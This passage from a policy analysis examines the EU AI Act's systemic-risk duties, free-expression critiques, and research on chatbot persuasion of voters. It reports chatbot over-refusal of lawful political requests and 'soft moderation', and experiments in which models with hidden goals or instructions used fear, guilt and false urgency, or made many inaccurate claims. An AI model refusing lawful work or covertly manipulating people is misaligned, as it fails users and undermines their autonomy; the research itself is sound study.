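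Calvet-Bademunt (2024) set out the argument in *Safeguarding Freedom of Expression in the AI Era*, shortly before the first draft of the Code appeared. The Act requires developers to deal with reasonably foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole", and he asked whether these include the effects of text that promotes a protest, opposes abortion or takes a side in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The Act does not specify this, and developers are also expected to protect values that often conflict, such as free expression and public security.

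The Commission then judges whether a developer has done enough. Technical staff handle the daily work, but they answer to a commissioner, who usually comes from politics. Calvet-Bademunt adds that public security and safety, both named in the Act, are among the reasons governments give most often for shutting down the internet.

A developer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for misjudging what the Commission wants, but it risks at most losing a customer by refusing a lawful request. Calvet-Bademunt therefore expects companies to put other interests ahead of free expression, especially when the authorities dislike the speech.

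David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, described the same incentive in 2018, warning that vague legal standards, combined with severe penalties and no prior review by a court, would push companies to remove lawful content. His more recent denial that Europe practises censorship is consistent with that warning, since a law can create a bad incentive before any company acts on it.

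Companies sometimes block too much when they fear legal liability. In 2024 users found that ChatGPT ended conversations when the name Brian Hood came up. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT made false statements about him. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues cite experts who think OpenAI hard-coded a block on the name, which would also have affected anyone else called Brian Hood.

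But vague duties can produce too little compliance as well as too much. Hood's threat was specific, so OpenAI knew exactly what to block. A developer with a duty to protect society as a whole doesn't know what to block, and it may respond with a long risk assessment that changes little in the model. Something like this has happened under the DSA, where X filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok.

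### What the Code's words on content require

The Code does not define "hateful" or "radicalising", which appear beside "false" in its list of examples. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt fairly object that this wording could cover legitimate political argument about immigration, Gaza or gender identity.

However, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that the Code treats such content as risks that "should be addressed and mitigated". A signatory must consider the examples when it looks for risks, but must reduce one only if it finds the risk both systemic and unacceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) makes the same distinction between these examples and the four specified risks.

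Under the recitals of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories should also resolve doubts about the appendix in good faith, considering how likely and severe a harm is and how the Act defines systemic risk. A company could therefore decide that its model's ability to write a harsh essay against immigration isn't a systemic risk. But the same recital requires signatories to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, and it doesn't mention free expression as a counterweight, so an official could also cite it to support a broad view of the duties.

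In a statement accompanying the final text, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to say clearly that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Almost any chatbot can write a false or hateful post, so this limit would leave most such posts outside the duties. The duties would still cover harmful manipulation, because every signatory must assess that risk regardless.

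The Commission's work on the DSA partly supports the critics. Its election guidelines recommend that large platforms change their terms to reduce the reach of AI content that depicts disinformation or misinformation, and much misinformation is lawful. Calvet-Bademunt also cites letters in which Breton treated disinformation as if it were illegal. If the AI Office read the word "false" the same way, developers would have reason to be cautious.

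### What protects speech

Calvet-Bademunt complained in 2024 that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, unlike the DSA's, does not mention freedom of expression. The Code partly addresses this complaint by including freedom of expression among the examples in Appendix 1.1.

This protection is weaker than it looks because a signatory can dismiss a risk to free expression that isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, though it can't dismiss manipulation. Refusing a question takes no advanced capability, so a company could easily conclude that excessive refusals are not a systemic risk.

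Under the Code's principle of proportionality, scrutiny and paperwork should match the size of the risk, but a safeguard need not be worth the lawful speech it blocks. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues report that other scholars have criticized the DSA on similar grounds, arguing that companies judge proportionality themselves and measure it against the risk. Calvet-Bademunt had wanted the Code to prioritize rebuttal and counterspeech over censorship, and to let journalists and researchers use models to study controversial topics, but the final text leaves the choice of safeguards to the company.

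The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights offers stronger protection, but it binds EU institutions, and national authorities when they implement EU law, rather than private developers. Article 11 guarantees freedom of expression, and under Article 52 any limit on it must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues doubt that the systemic-risk duties pass this test. If the AI Office ordered Mistral to make its model refuse questions about migration, Mistral could ask the EU's courts to annul the order. But if Mistral added the refusal on its own to avoid trouble, users would have no order to challenge.

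The European Court of Human Rights, whose case law influences EU law, protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". But it has let Estonia hold a news site responsible for its readers' comments, and let France convict a politician for comments that others left on his Facebook page. By October 2025, neither this court nor the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on AI-generated content, so developers can't be sure that judges would side with them.

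### The Dutch warning about voting advice

The Dutch data protection authority has asked companies to stop their chatbots from answering a lawful political question. In October 2025, about a week before a general election, it warned voters not to ask chatbots which party to choose. According to Euronews (2025), it had given ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked them for advice. It then compared the results with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that show users which parties fit their views.

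In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders' far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, the main left-wing alliance. One chatbot picked one of them more than 80% of the time. The Christian Democrats and the farmers' party BBB almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). The authority blamed chatbots' reliance on training data that nobody can check and on web pages that may be wrong or out of date.

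The authority called on companies to prevent people from using their chatbots for voting advice. It also said AI systems giving such advice should meet the AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems, and it sent its findings to the Commission. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam (2025) backed the warning. A Danish study later found that chatbots in Denmark also tended to favour certain parties, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

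Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt objected that Europeans routinely read partisan newspapers that urge them to vote a certain way, and asked why a chatbot should have to be more neutral. They also asked how anyone could measure neutrality impartially. They would prefer regulators to encourage competition between many models, including open-source ones, so that no company or government controls the answers.

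The objection about neutrality does not apply to everything the Dutch authority tested. If a voter gives a chatbot the Christian Democrats' positions and it tells her to vote for Wilders, the answer is wrong. More competition may not correct such errors, since the four chatbots came from four different companies and still favoured the same two parties.

The critics have a stronger case against the remedy. The companies could have corrected the errors, added a warning or sent users to StemWijzer, but the authority asked them to stop giving voting advice altogether. A filter built to do this might also block a voter who only asks which parties would build more houses.

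Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt present the case as a warning about the duties on systemic risk. But the press release doesn't mention those duties, only the separate rules on high-risk systems, which won't apply to systems intended to influence voting until December 2027. The case shows that a European regulator may ask for refusals, but it is little evidence of how the AI Office will use Article 55.

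The companies don't seem to have complied with the authority's request to stop the voting advice. A minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that he had spoken with chatbot companies about protecting elections, partly because of the authority's report. But when the authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot again before the 2026 municipal elections, months after its request, they were still giving voting advice. That advice overlooked local parties, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal elections*.

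In a separate test in October 2025, described in IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for*, Microsoft's Copilot did refuse to express a preference, because Microsoft doesn't allow it to. The answers in that test also depended heavily on the question. When asked in general terms what would be good for the Netherlands, ChatGPT named the centrist party D66 three-quarters of the time, although D66 seldom came first in the authority's test.

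### How often chatbots refuse

In February 2024, The Future of Free Speech first tested how chatbots respond to lawful requests on contested subjects. It updated this work in April 2025 and found that some models had become more open. Between 26 August and 10 September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ran a larger test, giving eight models the same 64 prompts. In 24 prompts they asked for the arguments behind a position, such as the claim that Covid-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory, and in the other 40 they asked for a Facebook post promoting one. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined or contradicted the request, but not if it did as asked and added counterarguments.

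| Developer and model in 2025 | Prompts accepted, 2024 | Prompts accepted, 2025 | Signed the Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | not tested | 100% | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | not tested | 95% | No |
| Mistral AI, Mistral Medium 3.1 | not tested | 95% | Yes |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 91% | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 71% | 80% | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 73% | Yes |

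Six models supplied every set of arguments and refused only Facebook posts. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 58% of the requested posts, whereas its predecessor had written none in 2024. The two Chinese models also refused some requests for arguments, always on subjects sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre. DeepSeek's model accepted 80% of all prompts, and Alibaba's accepted 53%.

The researchers chose the prompts themselves, wrote them in English, submitted each one once and asked no follow-up questions. The test was also small. Only three prompts separate 95% from 100%, and the 2024 set was even smaller, so the change between the two years is approximate. But the increases at Google and Anthropic are too large for these limits to explain easily.

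The figures give no evidence that EU law caused the refusals. The lowest acceptance rates for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic date from February 2024, six months before the AI Act entered into force. xAI signed the safety chapter, which contains all the Code's wording on hateful and false content, yet its model refused no requests. Meta declined to sign, and its model still refused a few.

The figures don't rule out the possibility that the Act leads developers to suppress lawful speech, either. The tests ended almost eleven months before the Commission could fine anyone. Llama 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were already on the market when the duties began, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply. The researchers also didn't compare users in Europe with users elsewhere.

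Companies have their own incentive to reduce refusals because customers dislike them. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for an earlier model, and OpenAI adopted a new training method for GPT-5 to reduce outright refusals. Companies also write vague rules without EU pressure. Seven of the eight companies had policies on disinformation, but none both defined the term and explained what harm the policy was meant to prevent.

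Refusal counts can also miss quieter restrictions. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* describes outright refusals as rare but finds modest evidence of "soft moderation", in which a model argues against what the user wanted. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton measured this for the same study by turning news headlines into questions of opinion. They found no outright refusals. But when they asked a GPT model or DeepSeek for a social media post answering "no", each wrote one answering "yes" 22% of the time. When they asked for "yes", GPT wrote "no" 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%. Some of these reversals may be mistakes, but a cautious developer could restrict speech this way without its model ever refusing a request.

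### A content ban with precise terms

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate two kinds of content, in far more precise language than it uses for the duties on systemic risk. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), Article 5 now bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as defined in an existing EU directive. It also bans systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent.

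The ban still allows a tool to alter a picture if the change neither exposes more of the person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity shown. The recitals also exclude cartoon-like and physically impossible images, and users who generate prohibited material by accident.

A company that sells an image generator breaks the rule if the system exists to produce the prohibited images. It also breaks the rule if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes, and the company lacks adequate safeguards. Being able to produce the images isn't enough on its own to put a system under the ban. Officials have to look at the images to enforce this, but they don't have to decide whether a political claim is true or whether an opinion harms society.

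Fines for breaking this rule can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaching the duties on systemic risk. If large fines alone led companies to block too much, this rule should cause the most overblocking. It may cause some, because it requires safeguards that are "reasonable and adequate" and "reliably prevent" the banned output, and neither phrase is exact. A developer could block all nudity, including medical illustrations and life drawings, but little political speech would be lost. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept narrow rules of this kind, provided they don't cover consensual uses or obvious satire.

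### What would count as evidence

The Chinese models' refusals to give arguments were all on subjects their government cares about, which is what suppression under government pressure looks like. If the AI Act had a similar effect, refusals would probably increase on subjects such as migration and European elections, and around a relevant date such as August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

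Researchers would need a comparison to distinguish suppression caused by the Act from a company's ordinary caution. They could send the same prompts to the same model from France and from Canada, which would reveal a filter that operates only in Europe. This test would miss refusals trained into the model, because those apply everywhere. To find those, researchers could track whether refusal rates diverge over several years between models above and below the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

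Even then, other European laws might be responsible. Defamation and privacy claims already give companies reason to avoid statements about named people, and the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software, apply from December 2026.

Nobody appears to have published either comparison, and the Commission has not announced any decision against a developer over a lawful answer. The critics' argument is therefore still a prediction. It is plausible, since the incentive they describe is real and the Commission has had its powers for only four months. The limited evidence available weighs slightly against it, because the measured refusal rates fell while the companies were preparing for the Act.

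The companies' files may contain better evidence. A Model Report must include the topics that a company wants its model to refuse, and each update to a company's risk framework must explain what changed and why. If immigration appeared among the refused topics soon after a meeting with the AI Office, that would strongly support the critics' case. But the Act's confidentiality rules cover these documents, so outsiders would probably need a leak, or a subpoena like the ones the House committee used to obtain documents about the DSA.

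## How far AI systems can change beliefs and votes

A duty to assess harmful manipulation imposes burdens, even if it has not yet led companies to suppress lawful speech. Those burdens are easier to justify if AI models can change many people's beliefs. Since Hugging Face complained in 2025 of a lack of convincing evidence, researchers have published experiments with more than 100,000 participants in total. The experiments found that a few minutes with a chatbot can change what people say they believe. Testing whether these conversations also change many votes is much harder.

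### What a conversation with a chatbot does

In most of the experiments, researchers pay people through an online survey platform to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI model that tries to change their minds. A randomly chosen control group usually chats about something non-political instead. If average agreement ends at 50 in the control group and 60 in the other group, the effect is 10 percentage points. That doesn't mean that 10 people in 100 changed sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees.

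In the largest set of experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 adults in Britain each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes. The average version of the chatbot moved them 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they disagreed at the start. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it wrote.

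Those experiments dealt with policies, and voters often hold firmer views about candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. These conversations shifted preferences towards that candidate by more than video advertisements usually do. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the same conversations might work differently in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

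Even expert human persuaders do worse than AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares recent models with several groups of people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. One group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. They moved participants 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, trailed the AI by 5.9 points.

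The same canvassers also raised money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked for over seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

AI models can also get people to act on political causes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, people had to visit a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Most of this effect came from people who already supported the cause, so a campaign could use a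 chatbot to increase turnout among its supporters without changing anyone's mind, though signing a petition online takes much less effort than voting.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Larger models are more persuasive, which raises the fear that whoever owns the largest will have the most influence. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a tenfold increase in the computation used for training added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same estimated size differed by about twice as much, 11.8 points against 8.6, because OpenAI had changed its *post-training*, the further training that shapes how a finished model answers.

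The researchers also tried post-training aimed directly at persuasion. They trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that reply. The method raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Someone with little computing power could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, though the small model relied on a version of GPT-4o to pick its replies.

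These results weaken the argument that manipulation is specific to the most advanced models, though the Code's signatories must still assess it. A small model that someone else has trained to persuade could fall outside the rules.

Personalisation mattered less than many people had feared. Models given details such as a participant's starting opinion, age, gender and party were about 0.4 points more persuasive, and no method of personalising added a full point. The Code names personalised targeting as one means of harmful manipulation, so these results help test the assumption that personalisation makes manipulation more effective. However, the experiments didn't test companion chatbots, which would learn far more about a person from months of private conversation than a short questionnaire reveals.

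The number of factual claims was the biggest factor in how persuasive the models were. The researchers instructed models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

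In the contest with the debaters, the AI wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this explained the AI's advantage by limiting it to human reply length and speed. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was then only as persuasive as the coached debaters, who were some of the best in the world.

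This probably also explains an earlier result that seems to contradict the others. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with over 10,000 people and found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Their chatbots followed training materials for canvassers, which stress listening and rapport, and typically wrote under 300 words in the whole conversation, while the AI that beat the debaters wrote that much in one reply. Chen, Kalla and colleagues also used older models.

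Facts seem to matter less when the aim is to make people act. In the petition experiments, the versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Instructing the AI to provide information on the issue was the least effective of eight strategies, though it still added 16.2 points. Asking for a small commitment and then a larger one added 20.6, and mixing all the techniques added 23.7. Some of these techniques, such as making people imagine how they would regret doing nothing, work through pressure more than evidence. They come closer to manipulation in the ordinary sense, although fundraisers use them lawfully every day.

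### Persuasion and false claims

The chatbots that made the most factual claims also got a larger share of them wrong. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker to judge more than 466,000 claims and compared its ratings with those of professionals. The AI rated 81% of the claims accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

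It doesn't follow that false claims persuade better. David Rand of MIT, who worked on both this research and the election experiments, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A simpler explanation is that a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones. When the researchers told one large model to make information up, it was no more persuasive than before, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

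Participants in the debaters' experiments did not notice the errors. Those who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think that the other side had lied, and participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Voters therefore have little protection against false claims in a conversation that seems well informed.

The errors may also help one political side more than the other. In all three countries where Lin and colleagues tested candidates, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who wrote a commentary on the paper, warned that AI could end up "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". A regulator who acted on this finding would restrict right-wing messages more often, and many Americans would see that as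 the censorship their government complains of.

### Whether manipulation adds anything to argument

Most of this evidence concerns lawful persuasion. The chatbots argued for one side, mostly with true claims, as campaigners do. In Europe and the US, a campaigner who misstates a housing figure usually breaks no law, and neither does the operator of a chatbot that makes the same mistake. The Code's definition of deception is broader and could cover a chatbot that gets three in ten claims wrong, even if nobody meant it to mislead.

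Chen and colleagues had one chatbot claim to be human and another say it was an AI, and the two were equally persuasive. The Act's disclosure rule for chatbots may therefore do little to protect voters from persuasion, although people may have other good reasons to want to know that they are talking to an AI.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran nine experiments on manipulation with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India, covering public policy, investment and health supplements. Some participants read cards presenting only one side. Others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy. The researchers told one version of the model to pursue the goal without inventing facts or deceiving anyone, and the other to use manipulative techniques, such as appealing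 to fear or guilt, creating false urgency, or casting doubt on the news and other sources around the person.

With the instruction, 30% of the model's replies in the policy conversations contained a manipulative technique, compared with 9% when it had only the goal. But the results on policy were almost the same. The table gives the share of people who changed sides, among those who initially opposed the position that the cards or the model promoted.

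| Subject | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The manipulative AI worked better than the AI with a hidden goal on health supplements, but the small differences between them on policy and investment could be due to chance. A similar pattern appeared when participants could sign a petition on the policy, which the researchers had invented for the study. About 34% signed after reading the cards, 39% after talking to the AI with a hidden goal and 40% after talking to the manipulative one.

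So on political questions, one-sided argument produced nearly all of the persuasive effect. A developer that removed every manipulative technique from its model might barely reduce the model's power to change political opinions. To reduce it substantially, the developer would have to limit how much information the model gives or which causes it will argue for, and both kinds of speech are lawful.

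The experiment has limits, most of which Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge. Ethics rules kept them from doing serious harm, so they couldn't test a campaign of intimidation or exploit a participant's grief. They didn't study AI as a tool for producing propaganda. Another AI model counted the manipulative techniques, and it agreed with human judges only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult examples. Google tested its own product, although it published its methods.

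### Why votes are harder to change than survey answers

The participants in these experiments were paid to take part, whereas a campaign has to find voters, get their attention and keep it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. In the comparison with debaters and canvassers, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. People bored by politics are the least likely to start such a conversation, and they are often the voters a campaign most wants to reach.

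Chen and colleagues estimated that, including the cost of getting people's attention, a campaign would spend $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded by chatbot, compared with $100 by conventional methods. However, a campaign can extend its reach by buying more advertising, while chatbots depend on people being willing to talk to them. In May 2025 the researchers concluded that chatbots probably posed no substantial threat to democratic societies, but that the risk would grow as more people used them.

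Effects also fade. Four groups of researchers went back to their participants later:

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the AI's effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Five weeks | 57% |
| Lin and colleagues | More than a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Five to ten months | 14% |

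In the last row, an effect of 12.9 points shrank to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect, leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it is the longest so far. The gain in charitable giving had vanished after four and a half months. Because the effects fade, a message in the last week before an election matters much more than one sent months earlier.

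Finally, the experiments had one persuader at a time. In an election, voters also hear from the other party, their families and the news. Two equally persuasive chatbots on opposite sides might largely cancel each other out, as rival advertising often does.

These doubts are weaker than they were in 2025. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without being paid to. The Dutch data protection authority found that chatbots steered voters towards two parties even though they had not been told to persuade anyone. Voters who ask for advice are also more open to it than voters who get an unwanted text message. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations make an effect last or grow.

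### Elections and influence operations

AI appears to have had little effect on the elections of 2024, the first big test of its influence. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found fewer than 30 viral cases of AI-generated content across the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no sign that these had altered a result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated that year. But Meta has an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers can't label AI content that they don't recognise or that people receive in private.

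The best-known attempt at deception in 2024 had no visible effect. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January, thousands of Democrats received a phone call in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden urged them not to vote. Biden won easily. Federal regulators fined the consultant behind the call $6 million. The call was a lie about voting, which is easier to prohibit than an argument about policy.

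Covert foreign operations also gained little from AI at first. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models for tasks such as writing comments and translating articles. It said none had reached a meaningfully larger audience as a result. AI had made content cheaper to produce, but the operators still had to find readers. The Romanian campaign on TikTok achieved far more, but it is unclear how much AI contributed, and the court that annulled the election didn't estimate how many votes had changed.

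This evidence is getting old. The operations of 2024 mostly used AI to write posts, which the experiments have found less persuasive than conversation. By 2026, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, both political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. They cite a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election and a threat report that Anthropic published in September. These reports are not evidence that the conversations won votes, but the absence of damage in 2024 is weak evidence about tools that campaigns had hardly begun to use.

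Small effects on an election are also hard to detect afterward. If a campaign moved 0.3% of voters, ordinary polling error would hide the effect. Researchers can therefore say that AI caused no landslide, but can't rule out that it mattered in a close race somewhere.

### A close election, worked through

Suppose 5 million people vote in a state, and candidate A is on course to lose by half a percentage point, or 25,000 votes. A month before polling day, her campaign launches a chatbot as persuasive as the ones that beat the debaters, with an immediate effect of 12.9 points. The fading rate below comes from the 2025 experiments. The other figures are assumptions that readers can replace with their own.

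| Step | Assumption | Votes gained by A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to the chatbot | Each point on the scale equals one voter in 100 | 645,000 |
| Few people really do | 2% of voters, or 100,000 people, finish a conversation | 12,900 |
| Opinions aren't votes | One in three of these changes carries over to the ballot | 4,300 |
| The effect fades | 40% is left on polling day | 1,720 |
| The other side responds | The rival's chatbot wins back half | 860 |

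The first row is already a generous estimate, because people can move along a scale without changing sides. If all 860 people would otherwise have voted for the rival, the gap narrows by 1,720 votes, since each switch gives A a vote and takes one from the rival. A still loses by more than 23,000. The 12.9-point effect in the experiment shrinks to about 0.03 points in the election.

A small effect could still decide a very close race. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But elections that close are rare, and a campaign usually can't tell beforehand whether it is in one.

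Whether A wins depends on how many voters the campaign reaches and whether the rival also has a chatbot. If the rival has none and the campaign talks to its 100,000 people on the last day, so that the effect on them doesn't fade, the gap closes by 8,600 votes and A still loses. If the campaign reaches 20% of voters a month before the election and the rival has a chatbot, the gap closes by 17,200 votes and A still loses. If it reaches 20% and the rival has no chatbot, the gap closes by 34,400 votes and A wins.

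Voters already bring political questions to popular AI assistants, while a campaign would struggle to get a million people to discuss politics with its own chatbot. A slight slant in a popular assistant would probably move each person much less than a deliberate attempt to persuade, but it would reach far more people, and the rival party couldn't easily answer it. This is the strongest reason to put a duty on the developers of general-purpose models, and not just on the campaigns that use them. It applies even if the model never lies, since a chatbot could produce every vote in the table with accurate but one-sided information.

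## Whether manipulation can be identified and limited without judging content

A chatbot can sway voters with accurate but one-sided information, so a rule against manipulation has to do more than forbid lies. The American charge that such a rule is censorship is hard to answer if officials can apply it only by judging whether a message's politics are sound, but much weaker if they can look at how the message reaches people and how it affects them.

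### What separates manipulation from persuasion

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from the broad idea that manipulation gets people to do something they were not at first inclined to do. Every successful election campaign does that, so a usable definition needs a further condition. Two difficult cases help show what each proposed definition would cover. In one, a government prints a photograph of a diseased lung on cigarette packets, next to a true sentence about cancer. In the other, a political party runs a chatbot under its own name that argues for the party all day and sometimes frightens people.

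*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) adds concealment. It defines manipulation as deliberately and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert when people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. The cigarette packet hides nothing, so by this definition it isn't manipulation. A canteen that puts the salad at eye level may well be manipulating its customers, although the benefit might justify it. This account would suit a regulator, who could check whether something is hidden without having an opinion on smoking or the party.

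Users of a party's chatbot know whose it is, but they may not know that its instructions tell it to bring up burglary whenever someone mentions living alone. Under the definition, that is hidden influence, because the users don't know the strategy. A label with the party's name would not change this, and a regulator would have to see the instructions to detect the strategy.

Robert Noggle reviews the main accounts of manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). He objects to the view that manipulation must be hidden, since people usually notice nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips yet call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are mostly failed attempts at concealment. That explanation fits a scheming colleague better than a teenager who openly begs for a phone. *Autonomy and online manipulation*,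 a reply to their paper in the same journal, argues that only experiments can show whether manipulative technology undermines people's autonomy.

An older idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond subliminal advertising, which probably works far less well than its reputation suggests. If it includes any non-rational influence, it covers the photograph on the packet and a smart suit at a job interview. The idea also misses the candidate who privately despises religion but quotes scripture to win over believers, since his trick works only if they reason from what he says.

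Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery that leads people into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. This account gives the most sensible answers in the two cases, because the packet is acceptable if smoking is as dangerous as the picture makes it feel, and the chatbot is acceptable until it exaggerates. But an official applying it has to know how frightened people ought to be. Doctors can judge that for lung cancer, but nobody can judge it for immigration in a way that all parties would accept.

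Some versions of the trickery account avoid the problem by using the manipulator's own standards, so that a speaker manipulates if he offers reasons he thinks are bad. It is unclear whether a language model has beliefs in this sense, but its operator gives it written instructions. If a political party instructs its chatbot to warn pensioners about a cut that the party knows nobody has proposed, an official can show that this is a trick without taking a view on pensions.

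Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the trickery account "fails where it matters most". As Noggle summarises Klenk's own view, a manipulator doesn't care whether his method shows people any reasons for what he wants. This view fits AI systems well. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, had a chatbot send whichever reply a second model predicted would change a person's mind most, regardless of whether it gave a good reason. An inspector could discover such a design from a company's training records without reading any conversations. But advertisers also test slogans and keep the ones that sell, so Klenk's view would also cover much ordinary marketing.

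Manipulation can also be pressure that falls short of force, such as a threat to sulk. Some of this pressure can be counted, for example how often a chatbot repeats a request after the user has said no.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has tried to write a definition of manipulation that law could use. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) treats an influence as more manipulative the less chance it gives people to think a choice through. His later definition, in *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025), refers to influence that fails to respect people's ability to do so. He considers whether graphic cigarette warnings are manipulative and makes the answer depend partly on evidence. If people understand the risks better after seeing the picture, there is a good argument that it didn't manipulate them. Even if they don't, the number of lives saved may still justify it.

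Under this definition, an openly partisan chatbot could still be manipulative. Sunstein's examples include a campaign advertisement that sets accurate quotations, taken out of context, to frightening music. He also notes that if a cinema announced that its previews contained subliminal advertising, the audience could still reasonably object. The philosopher Anne Barnhill persuaded him that the definition has a gap, which she discusses in a commentary on his article (Barnhill 2016). Some judgements, such as attraction to a person, are properly automatic, and someone might manipulate those without interfering with reflection.

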